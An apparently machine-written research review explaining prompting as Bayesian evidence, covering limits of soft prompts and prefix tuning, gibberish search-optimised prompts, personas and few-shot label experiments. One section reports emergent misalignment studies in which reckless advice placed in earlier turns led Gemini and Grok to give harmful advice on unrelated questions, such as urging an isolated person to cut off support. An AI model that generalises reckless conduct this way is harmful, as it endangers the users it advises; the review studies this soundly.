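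It is harder to explain why, on GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best prompts for both negative and positive reviews. The unknown training distribution could be the cause, but nobody can do the calculation for real text that settled the matter for coins. The search also covered only prompts that Gemini had written. Even within that list, it took about 1,700 reviews to have an even chance of finding the best prompt, while studies that optimise prompts typically use about 200 examples.

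### Targets that evidence cannot select

Some targets are out of reach of any prompt. Genewein and colleagues worked out which ones, assuming a perfect Bayesian predictor and prompts made of ordinary tokens.

A single task that had some probability in training is always within reach, given a long enough prompt.

A prompt generally cannot make a predictor behave ideally for a mixture of tasks. Suppose the target is a coin drawn at random from a pair, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. The ideal predictor starts at 50%, moves quickly as the first flips come in, and settles at 20% or 80%. If a predictor was trained on coins of every bias, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails also puts it at 50%, but such a prompt is evidence of a fair coin. The more balanced flips the prompt contains, the less the predictor responds to later ones. After three heads and three tails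 in the prompt, a new head raises its estimate to 56%. The ideal predictor would go to 68%, and the trained predictor with no prompt goes to 67%. Wenliang and colleagues found that, among prompts of up to 100 flips, the empty one is best for this pair of coins. For a pair with biases of one third and one half, which are closer together, the best prompt was 14 heads and 20 tails.

If all biases of a coin are equally likely beforehand, the posterior after any prompt of n flips has a single peak and a variance of at most about 1/(4n). No prompt can therefore produce a posterior with one peak at 20% and another at 80%.

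The third case is a target that differs substantially from every training task. For example, no prompt can hold a predictor trained on the 20% and 70% coins at 60%. A prompt of five heads and five tails works well for the very next flip, giving a prediction of 59.8%. But flips of a 60% coin fit the 70% coin better than the 20% coin on average, so as the predictor sees more of them, it gradually becomes certain of the 70% coin and stays there. If the training coins had covered the whole range of biases, a particular bias that never came up would not count as substantially different. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what would count for large models, because nobody knows the training distribution well enough.

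The rule about mixtures has exceptions. If the training data come from just two coins, with biases of one third and two thirds, a balanced prompt leaves both equally probable. Genewein and colleagues also construct a training distribution in which the prompt is a program that specifies the desired mixture, so a prompt can produce any computable mixture of coins. They call this construction artificial, but it may be closer to ordinary text than that suggests, since documents often describe something and then present it. Wenliang and colleagues note that one can ask a language model for a sequence with 70% ones, and that their theory does not cover such requests.

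A universal predictor, which gives some prior probability to every computable distribution, can approximate any of them with a suitable prompt. The prompts may have to be very long, and whether short ones would be enough is an open problem.

### Six flips, six vectors and new weights

Genewein and colleagues tested these limits on small transformers and LSTMs they had trained on flips of coins of every bias. They gave each network six inputs before the flips it had to predict, and compared the best of the 64 possible sequences of real flips with a soft prompt of six tuned vectors.

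The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No sequence of six flips was enough to produce optimal predictions. By the formula above, one head and five tails lead to an estimate of 25%, and six tails to 12.5%. The estimate would also keep changing with each new flip, whereas the best prediction for a known coin stays the same. The soft prompt produced optimal predictions on both kinds of network. Its predictions remained good for up to 200 flips, although Genewein and colleagues had tuned it on sequences of 50.

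The second target was an equal mixture of a 20% and an 80% coin. Soft prompts improved the predictions but did not reach the optimum, even at a length of 25 vectors. Full retraining and LoRA, which both change the weights, made the transformer match the ideal predictor for the mixture. LoRA does this by adding a small trainable correction to the weight matrices. Both methods make the network worse at its original task, so one must keep a copy of the old weights to retain the original performance.

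The Bayesian theory did not guarantee that the tuned vectors would fail on the mixture, because the proof covers only real flips and the vectors put the networks into internal states that no flips produce. The vectors still failed, so the theory's limits held in a case where it does not strictly apply.

### What a prefix changes in attention

A different argument leads to a similar conclusion about old and new tasks. It starts from attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions. At each position, attention assigns the available positions weights that add up to 1 and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions.

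Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, analysed what happens to this average under prefix tuning. In this method, described in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), a developer freezes the model's weights and tunes a few vectors that stand before the input at every layer. A soft prompt supplies such vectors only at the first layer, so anything a soft prompt can do, a prefix can do too. If the prefix is a single vector that attracts a share α of the attention, then

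new output = α × (vector from the prefix) + (1 − α) × (old output)

The prefix reduces the attention on every word of the input by the same proportion, so a word that had twice as much attention as another still has twice as much. The prefix also pushes the output in the same direction whatever the input contains.

Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order. When it begins its answer, it attends mostly to the smallest numbers. Retraining the whole model to sort in descending order shifted its attention to the largest numbers, and it learned the task. Prefix tuning could not shift the model's attention, and the output was unsorted. The researchers conclude that prefixes can bring out and combine skills from pretraining, but may be unable to teach a task that needs a new attention pattern.

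The formula also plausibly explains Genewein and colleagues' results. Their transformer had one attention layer. To predict a known coin, it has to ignore the flips it receives, and a prefix can make it do so by attracting nearly all the attention. Predicting the mixture requires it to respond to the first flips more sharply than before, and diluting the attention they get does not help.

How far this applies to large models is less clear. The formula assumes that a layer's input stays the same, which is true only of the first layer, because the prefix changes the input to every later layer. An early abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called these methods "strictly less expressive" than full retraining, but the published version replaced "strictly" with "potentially". *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes considerably changed attention patterns in real language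 models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. The prefixes still performed badly, which suggests that fixed attention is not the main reason for their weakness. The disagreement is partly about wording, because a prefix that takes attention from everything else does change the overall pattern.

A year later, the same group proved an apparently opposite result in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), which shows that prefix tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. For sequence-to-sequence functions, the required depth grows linearly with sequence length, according to the review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025). *Ask, and it shall be given* proves a similar theorem about prompts, that some finite-size transformer can compute any computable function if it gets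 the right prompt.

These results do not contradict the sorting experiment, because they show what is possible with some suitable set of weights, while the experiment used weights already trained on something else. When the weights are fixed in advance, failures are easy to construct. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes a dataset of two examples sharing one token that a single-layer transformer, under mild assumptions, cannot memorise with any soft prompt. Where a model trained on trillions of tokens of text lies between these extremes is an empirical question.

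### How much a prompt can specify

Prompts made of ordinary tokens are also limited by their number. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a one-token prompt can select at most V different behaviours, but there are V^V ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question. A vocabulary of ten gives ten prompts and ten billion assignments. Petrov and colleagues proved that a single tuned vector can select any of these assignments, given a transformer built for the purpose. In a real model, LLaMA-7B, trying each of the 32,000 tokens as a prompt gave 24,426 different completions, while an incomplete search over vectors in the same position found 46,812.

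Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, extend this to longer prompts. If prompt length can grow only as a fixed power of answer length, then for some sets of questions no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers. They also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known fast method always finds it. The number of sample questions has to grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length for performance on them to carry over to new questions.

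Their results on length are more surprising. Prompts much shorter than the task rarely help, and with prompts much longer than the task, the transformer gives the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token. The second result resembles the effect of a very large α in the formula above. It seems too pessimistic for trained models, since people regularly ask short questions about long documents and get different answers to different questions.

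The user may also fail to put the task into words. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. The right treatment depends on the exact severity, a number between 0 and 1, but all severities within the same tenth of the range lead to the same report. The best a model can do is aim for the middle of that tenth. If the appropriate treatment varies around the severity with standard deviation σ, the average extra log loss is at least 1/(2400σ²) nats, or about 0.06 bits per patient for σ = 0.1. Training cannot remove this loss.

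Mguni and colleagues generalise this to any set of tasks that requires more information than the prompt conveys, and conclude that language models cannot be universal problem solvers through prompting alone. The theorem is sound, but the conclusion matters less in practice than it sounds. A thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could in principle carry about 15,600 bits, which is enough to distinguish far more tasks than anyone will ever need. Usually the prompt falls short because the user left out something they could have included, as when the patient doesn't mention that the pain is closer to a seven than a six.

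They also derive a second limit, which applies even when the model has inferred the task perfectly. If the true probability of an emergency is 90% and a safety rule keeps the model from stating more than 60%, the best permitted answer increases the expected log loss by about a third of a bit per case.

### Prompts that are not evidence

The conditioning account applies straightforwardly when the prompt could occur in the training data. Ten heads in a row are rare, but the 70% coin does produce them. A soft prompt cannot occur in any text, so it has no likelihood under any latent task. For the 20% coin, it can still reasonably be described as acting like a large amount of evidence, since a long enough run of real flips would have led to the same predictions.

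The description fails for untrained networks. Genewein and colleagues tuned soft prompts for a transformer with random weights, which had learned no tasks and so had no meaningful prior over them. Yet with the right six vectors, it came close to the ideal predictor both for coins of every bias and for the mixture of two coins. Its predictions quickly got worse beyond the 50 flips used for tuning, and soft prompts had little effect on an untrained LSTM. Trained transformers and LSTMs had behaved much alike, so the difference must come from their architectures.

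Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, explain how a prompt can in principle make a random transformer approximate a chosen function. Attention weights depend on how well the current input matches each vector in the prompt. Solving a set of linear equations gives a prompt for which each weight falls off with distance along a Gaussian curve. The prompt then works as a table of stored points and their values, and the network returns an average in which the nearest points count most. This is Nadaraya–Watson regression, a long-established statistical method, and with enough stored points it can approximate any reasonably smooth function. All the information about the task is in the prompt, and the random network only does the averaging. The method requires a trade-off between the length of the prompt, the size of its vectors and the width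 of the network.

Soft prompts for real language models may not work this way. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tuned prefixes for a GPT-2 with random weights to test how much a prefix can learn on its own. The results were barely better than always guessing the most common label, whereas the same method did well on the trained GPT-2. So on language tasks, tuned prefixes seem to depend heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. Predicting coin flips is much easier, because a network needs only two counts to do it.

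Looking up the real token closest to each vector in a soft prompt may not reveal what the prompt means. The main hypothesis of *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) is that for any text, even one describing a different task, there is a soft prompt whose closest tokens spell out that text and that performs the intended task nearly as well as the best soft prompt.

### Strings that nobody would write

Prompts made of real tokens can be just as strange. Since Wallace and colleagues (2019) and AutoPrompt (Shin and colleagues, 2020), researchers have searched automatically for strings that produce a desired output. Many of these searches use the network's gradients to help choose which token to replace. According to *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), the original purpose was to find better prompts for practical tasks, such as extracting facts from a model. Interest in that declined as models became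 better at following ordinary language, but the strings remained puzzling because many are unintelligible.

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) started from ordinary prompts and searched for strings with a similar effect, which they called evil twins. They used maximum likelihood, looking for the string that made the original prompt's outputs most probable. Many of the resulting strings made no sense to a human reader, and they also worked on models other than the one used to find them.

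Some of this fits the conditioning account. A string can be unlike anything in the training text and still contain strong evidence, just as ten heads favour the 70% coin more than a typical run does. The coin result holds for the exact Bayes predictor, so a strange optimal prompt doesn't prove that the network has a flaw. The transfer between models also fits, as it did for Wang and colleagues' examples, although it could also come from flaws that similar networks share.

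Other findings suggest that machine-made prompts do more than provide the usual evidence in compressed form. *Evil twins are not that evil* reviews work in which these prompts often took a different path through a model's layers than comparable natural text. If they only compressed the evidence, one might expect similar internal states. Experiments that shuffled the tokens are inconclusive, because whether machine-made prompts were more, less or about equally robust depended on the model family.

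Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that the search itself is to blame for the gibberish. The usual method looks for the prompt q that maximises P(a | q), the probability of a desired answer a. But someone who wants to know which question probably led to the answer should maximise the posterior

P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) P(q)

where P(q) is the probability of the question as a piece of text. Leaving out P(q) treats all strings as equally plausible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. If even a minute fraction of these happen to give the answer a high probability, they will vastly outnumber the sensible questions that do.

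Nando Tezoh and colleagues compared two ways of finding a prompt that leads to a given answer, using Llama-3.2-1B and 371 pairs of questions and answers. A standard gradient-guided search found strings that made the answer more probable than the real question did, but were almost impossible as text. One string for the answer "Sebastian Vettel" contained "accused Plantae.VERSION roli Batman". The other method sampled prompts from the posterior distribution given the answer. It repeatedly proposed small edits and accepted them with a probability that depended on how probable the prompt was as text and how probable it made the answer. For the same answer, this gave "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". An AI judge found the sampled question the most plausible of four candidates in 329 of the 371 cases, though the answer was slightly less probable after the sampled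 question than after the real one.

The argument explains why a search that ignores P(q) returns gibberish. But even with P(q) included, the gradient-guided search still produced mostly nonsense when it started from random tokens. Its output was much more fluent when it started from a question written by a model trained to generate questions from answers. The sampler always started from such a question and accepted only about 2% of its proposed edits, so part of its advantage probably came from the starting point.

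The argument also leaves open why a nonsensical string makes the answer more probable. Sometimes the reason is visible, as when another search for Vettel returned a string containing "championships tyres gearbox Sebastian", words that are fairly good evidence of motor racing in any order. (The model answered "Václav Adams", a name apparently assembled from the end of the string.) The string with Batman and Plantae also contains "driver", but little else in it points to racing, let alone to Vettel. Training hardly corrects predictions after such unlikely sequences, so the model's response to them may be poor evidence of the distribution it learned. Explaining that response would require tracing how the network's weights process those particular tokens.

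## Prompts as evidence about who is writing and what kind of text it is

If a language model infers who wrote a prompt and what kind of document it belongs to, the prompt's tone and the writer's apparent competence should affect the answer, even when they have nothing to do with the question.

### One author, many characters or a whole situation

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models sometimes infer roughly what the prompt's likely writer believes, wants and intends, and that this shapes what they write next. He gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabegas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes root vegetables are sentient, so to continue the sentence plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who does would believe.

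Andreas demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the propositions in a set A, a third believe those in a set B, and a third believe both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas trained a small LSTM on 10,000 articles with no author information. The LSTM then generated articles, of which 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author and 36% only an author who believes both sets. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

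That is close to the best possible accuracy. Suppose that the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, and that each proposition is one token. A proposition from A rules out a B author, and an A author is twice as likely to write it as an author who believes everything. After five propositions from A, the odds are 32 to 1 in favor of an A author. The only unavoidable errors occur when an author who believes everything happens to draw all five propositions from the same set. Authors who believe everything are a third of the total, and one in 16 of them does this, so the best possible accuracy is 47/48, or 97.9%.

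Real models are less reliable and can produce text that no author with coherent beliefs would write. When Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", the model added that she always made it when the narrator was a child.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot built on a base model as playing a part. A hidden introduction describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as such a character would. Unlike an actor, who knows the part in advance, the model starts with a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on. Shanahan and colleagues therefore also call the model a simulator and the characters simulacra, terms they take from an earlier essay.

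Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object has not picked one, and only produces answers that are consistent with its previous ones. Suppose the answers so far fit a hamster, a rabbit and a guinea pig. If the user asks for the solution and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name the hamster first and then the rabbit. Someone who had picked an object at the start would name the same one every time. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could also do this if it recorded an object in a hidden monologue. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they could record an object there.

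Andreas disagrees with Shanahan and colleagues less than their terms suggest. Andreas also says that a model starts without committing to any set of beliefs and gets information about the speaker from each token. In Bayesian terms, the range of characters is the posterior over writers, which narrows to a single character once one writer has nearly all the probability.

The disagreement with Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, is more substantial. They think a capable model is unlikely to simulate only an author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. In their view, the model predicts what a kind of camera would record. The camera is the whole procedure that turns events in the world into training text, including how developers scrape and filter the web. A model may therefore use a prompt to infer things about the world beyond the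 text's author. For example, if a prompt reports that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model trained on text saying he grew up there might instead infer that there was an earthquake.

On this view, a prompt can supply only an observation, never a fact. A page headed "New York Times" may come from the newspaper or from someone imitating it. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it replied that there is no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, naming a research organisation, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. As they point out, this shows only that the model predicted a document that claims to solve the problem. It may not be the model's best attempt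 at solving it. (The model had also been through post-training, which makes the result harder to interpret.)

All these versions make much the same predictions for a short question with one author. They differ more when a prompt contains several people's words. If the latent variable is a single author, a foolish remark anywhere in the prompt is evidence that whoever writes next is foolish, whereas a latent variable that covers the whole situation allows the remark to be attributed to the person who made it.

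### How much a writer's mistakes should matter

A small calculation illustrates the effects to expect. Suppose 20% of programmers are careless and put a bug in 30% of their functions, while the rest are careful and put one in 5%. The prompt contains some finished functions, and the model writes the next one as the same programmer would.

| Functions in the prompt | Probability of a careless programmer | Probability of a bug in the next function |
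|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| One with a bug | 60% | 20% |
| Two with bugs | 90% | 27.5% |
| Ten without bugs | 1.2% | 5.3% |

One bug in the prompt doubles the usual rate of bugs in the next function. Good code lowers the usual rate by half at most, because no programmer in this population has a bug rate below 5%. A prompt that implies expertise should therefore improve the output only up to the level of the best writers the model could plausibly be predicting. Hubinger and colleagues similarly conclude that a very capable model that predicts present-day text will not do a task at a superhuman level if nobody today could, even if the model has the ability. They also warn that if a prompt presents such a feat as real, the model might infer a strange explanation, such as that another AI wrote the text.

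Conduct should work the same way as competence. If people who give reckless financial advice also tend to be reckless about other things, a few examples of such advice in a prompt should make a model's answers about health or friendship more reckless. The size of the effect depends on how strongly these kinds of recklessness go together in the training text.

### Code that follows buggy code

OpenAI tested the prediction about mistakes on Codex, a family of GPT models that it had trained further on public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, and that the gap between buggy and clean prompts grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote correct code more often than smaller ones after either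 kind of prompt.

The growing gap makes sense if models treat prompts as evidence about who wrote them. A model can take a bug as a sign of a careless programmer only if it can tell buggy code from correct code, and small models are worse at this.

A later experiment found a larger effect, but it is weaker evidence that models infer who is writing. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes tests in which four models had to finish a function whose existing lines contained a small change that could cause a bug. On one set of problems, the change reduced the share they solved at the first attempt from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. But a model could fail this test without inferring anything about the programmer. Suppose a function should add up a list, but the existing lines subtract each number instead. The usual ending, which returns the total, is now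 wrong. The models' most common completions stayed the same, which suggests that they often ignored the change. The fall is also too steep to be explained by models imitating a careless programmer, since even careless programmers get many functions right. The Codex test avoids this problem because its bugs were in finished examples and the new function did not depend on them.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 real bugs that programmers had later fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave each model the code up to the faulty line and compared the line it wrote next with the old bug and with the fix. GPT-4 wrote the correct line 12% of the time, compared with 30% for ordinary code. On average, the models produced about as many buggy lines (149) as correct ones (151), and 44% of their bugs were identical to the original programmer's (83%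 for GPT-4o).

This does not test whether mistakes lead to more mistakes, and the lower accuracy may only mean that these lines are harder to write. The exact matches are more informative because they suggest that the models were partly reproducing public code, errors included, as one would expect of a system trained to predict it. Developers now also train coding models with rewards for programs that pass tests, which favours correcting a bug over matching it. The Codex result is therefore weak evidence of how strongly current models respond to bugs.

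### Does it help to call the model an expert?

One early result strongly suggested that who seems to be writing a prompt affects how truthfully a model answers. TruthfulQA is a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas reports that models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with a standard prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had considered them carefully, and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so the models must already have been able to produce many of the true answers. However, the Professor Smith prompt also contained truthful examples and described the professor's wish to be truthful, so the improvement may not have come from attributing the answers to a professor.

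Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested the effect of the persona alone. They gave nine open models from four families 2,410 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. They asked the questions with and without an opening sentence like "You are a lawyer" or "You are talking to a lawyer", using 162 different roles. No role significantly improved the results compared with leaving the sentence out; most made no significant difference, and some made the results worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than those that didn't. Telling a model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was.

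Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose considerably if they picked the best role for each question afterwards. Chance alone could produce such a rise, because 162 random guesses at a question with four options are almost certain to include the right answer. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, their predictions were often no better than picking one at random.

One possible defense of the conditioning account is that these models already answer as experts by default. All of them had been through post-training, and an exam question suggests a competent writer anyway. An expert role would then add little, just as clean code in the calculation above could only reduce the bug rate from 10% to 5%, and would do almost nothing if nearly all programmers were careful. But if the models already answer as experts, unsuitable roles should lower their accuracy. The 162 roles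 included mothers, friends and strangers, who are presumably worse at law exams than lawyers. Yet two of the Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, were insensitive to every role. The larger Llama 3 model did worse with more of the roles, which fits this defense better.

A persona may also change the style of an answer but not the knowledge behind it. Researchers can test this with questions for which the model can produce both the truth and a popular error, such as those in TruthfulQA. They would assign the model a persona who would probably believe the error. If the model sounds like that person but still answers correctly, the persona affects only style. If its accuracy falls as well, the model is also predicting what the person knows.

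The sentence "You are a physicist" may also be poor evidence that a physicist is writing, because physicists do not begin their papers that way and people who write the sentence are usually not physicists. This would fit the result from Wenliang and colleagues' slot-machine game, in which an ordinary demonstration by an expert was not the best evidence of skill. If this is why the label does not raise accuracy, a page of expert writing on an unrelated subject should raise it. Researchers could run the same comparison on a base model, whose default writer is less likely to be an expert.

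Any experiment with personas also has to rule out effects of wording. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) describes a suitable control, which is to give the model paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as personas. Since the paraphrases all mean the same thing, differences between their results show how much wording alone matters. A persona has an effect of its own only if it changes the results by more than that.

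### Reckless advice and unrelated questions

In emergent misalignment, a model given narrow examples of bad behavior also behaves badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first found this after fine-tuning models on such examples, and Afonin and colleagues later produced it with examples in the prompt alone. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritize the context made the misalignment worse.

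Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether it matters how a prompt presents bad advice. They presented eight answers containing reckless financial advice either as an assistant's replies to earlier prompts or as excerpts from documents to consult. They then asked 64 questions, most of them on other topics, and repeated the test with ten different sets of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30 percentage points more often with the replies than with the documents. For advice on extreme sports, the difference was 32 points. With documents, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 1%.

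One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. After the reckless replies, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt. When the prompt presented the same text as excerpts, Gemini suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

Liu and colleagues then varied the presentation of the financial advice further:

| Presentation of the reckless answers | Misaligned answers to other questions |
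|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

When the prompt asked the model to continue in the style of safe answers of the same length, none of its answers were misaligned. The harmful content was therefore necessary to produce misaligned answers, but not enough on its own.

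The difference between replies and documents is what we would expect if the model infers who is writing. An excerpt is evidence about the person quoted, who will not write the next answer. Results from Grok 4.1 fit this explanation especially well. 35% of its answers were misaligned when its own earlier turns contained the financial advice and the user asked it to continue in that style, compared with less than 2% when the same advice came from a software tool.

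Other results fit the conditioning account less well. Without a request to continue, reckless advice in a model's own earlier turns led to misaligned answers at most 4.8% of the time in both Gemini and Grok, even though those turns should be the best possible evidence about how the model will answer next. The effect on Gemini was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, because the model refused more often. Under that account, more examples should instead make the inference more certain.

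Liu and colleagues accept that instruction-following would explain why a request to continue has such a large effect. It does not fully explain the original 30-point difference, because those prompts contained no such request, and no instruction that an assistant who is reckless with money should also be reckless about loneliness. Gemini had to generalise from one to the other, and inferring a character is a natural way to do so.

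Liu and colleagues found no such difference in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Perhaps post-training gave a cautious assistant such a high prior probability in these models that eight examples could not outweigh it. That would be consistent with Bayes' rule, but so would almost any result unless someone measures the prior separately.

### When a model's own output becomes evidence

A model's own words also count as evidence once they become part of the prompt. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can lead to false beliefs even if the model predicts perfectly.

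In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records do not include the fact that the expert knew the answer beforehand.

As a predictor, the model does everything right. It gives each box a probability of one half. If it then learns that the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty:

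P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now suppose the model chooses a box itself, drawing at random according to its probabilities, and draws box 1. If it adds this choice to the record and applies the same formula, it again predicts a prize with certainty, as it would have if it had drawn box 2. But the choice didn't depend on where the prize was, so it isn't evidence of the prize's location, and the right probability is still one half.

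The mistake is to treat an intervention as an observation. When the expert chooses, the location of the prize determines the choice, so one can infer the location from it. When the model chooses, that connection is broken. Statisticians write do(open 1) for an action that someone imposes from outside in this way. The correct calculation leaves out the likelihood of the choice and keeps only the prior:

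P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = ½

The contents of the opened box are real evidence because the model did not produce them. Ortega and colleagues conclude that, in general, a model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

They apply the same reasoning to conversation. In an imagined exchange, a customer asks a fast-food chatbot what is on the menu, and it answers "Cheeseburgers". People who wrote such sentences in the training text had usually seen a menu. The chatbot has not, but once it has answered, it treats its own answer as a report from someone who had. It goes back to saying that the menu is cheeseburgers even after the customer has twice said that it is tacos.

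A model should still sometimes take into account what it has written. A word like "Denies" in a medical note should affect what follows, because the aim is a coherent document. In 20 questions, the chatbot's earlier answers should constrain its later ones, because there is no real object for them to misrepresent. The error arises when the model makes a claim about something outside the text that the supposed writer would have known and the model does not.

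Persona prompts rely on the same confusion. The user who types "Professor Smith" is not a professor and adds the name only to get better answers. If the model accounted for this, it would have no reason to change its predictions about the writer. The prompt works only if the model treats the name as it would in a document that was not written to prompt it.

One way to avoid the error is to put the missing information in the prompt. If the prompt states where the prize is, or includes the actual menu, the model's own choice of words adds no information, and both formulas give the same answer. The other way is to change the training. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act and then correcting it with what the expert would have done. The training records then contain the model's own uninformed choices, so half of the boxes it opens contain a frog.

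## Whether few-shot examples identify a known task or teach a new one

Ordinary few-shot examples cannot distinguish task recognition from task learning. A model that sorts film reviews gives the same answers whether it recognised the task from the examples or learned from them which reviews to call "positive" and which "negative". Researchers therefore tamper with the labels:

| Labels in the examples | If examples only identify a known task | If examples teach a rule |
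|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls towards guessing |
| Flipped ("negative" for good reviews) | The model keeps giving the usual labels | The model gives flipped labels |
| Arbitrary ("foo" and "bar") | Accuracy stays near guessing | Accuracy rises with more examples |

Random labels are a weak test of whether a model learns from its examples. With two classes, about half of the labels are correct by chance, so a model could learn from them and still do fairly well. Flipped labels are a better test because the examples and the model's knowledge from pretraining lead to opposite answers.

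### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in few-shot examples with random ones. They tested six models, from a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets (only six for the two largest models), with 16 examples in each prompt. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, did better than with no examples, although its classification score was nearly 10 points lower than with correct labels.

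Other changes to the examples often did more damage. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from elsewhere lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When the prompt listed inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, performance was about the same as with no examples. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show what kind of input to expect, which labels are available and how to lay out an answer. They wrote that their findings suggest models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the connection between inputs and labels. This supports Reynolds and McDonell's idea of task location, although Min and colleagues still consider examples the least ambiguous way to specify a task.

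The averages hid large differences between tasks. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the test on 17 classification datasets with GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. For each dataset, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of correct labels. The average slope was 0.309, so going from all correct labels to half correct would lower accuracy by about 15 points.

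Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers get an answer from the model. To classify a review, the direct method compares how probable each label is after the review. Min and colleagues also used a channel method, which compares how probable the review is after each label. Yoo and colleagues found that the channel method made the labels in the examples matter less. They also scored accuracy, whereas Min and colleagues used a measure that weights rare and common classes equally.

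They proposed a second measure, which asks how much of the benefit of examples depends on correct labels:

effect of correct labels = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no examples)

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 72% with random labels and 75% with correct ones, the effect is 3/25, or 12%.

Yoo and colleagues also noticed that labels mattered least on tasks the models could hardly do. A model performing near chance has little accuracy to lose, so a small drop under wrong labels is not evidence that it recognised the task. Min and colleagues acknowledge that several of their models did no better than chance on many datasets with the direct method.

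### Flipped labels and larger models

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped a growing share of the example labels in prompts for six two-class datasets, with 16 examples per class. They marked answers against the original labels, so a model that follows flipped examples should score far below 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer. No GPT-3 model of any size fell below about 50%. The flipped examples cancelled the label meanings these models had learned in training but did not teach them the reversed ones.

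Instruction tuning had mixed effects. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% with flipped labels, while the instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, never scored below chance. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, however, the smallest Flan-PaLM was 9.6 points more accurate than the untuned model of the same size. Tuning on tasks with ordinary labels apparently strengthened the usual meanings of words like "positive" and made the models better at using examples when no usual meaning interfered. The result for text-davinci-002 shows that tuned models can follow flipped labels too.

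Model size also made a large difference with arbitrary labels. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, and the one with 540 billion scored well above it.

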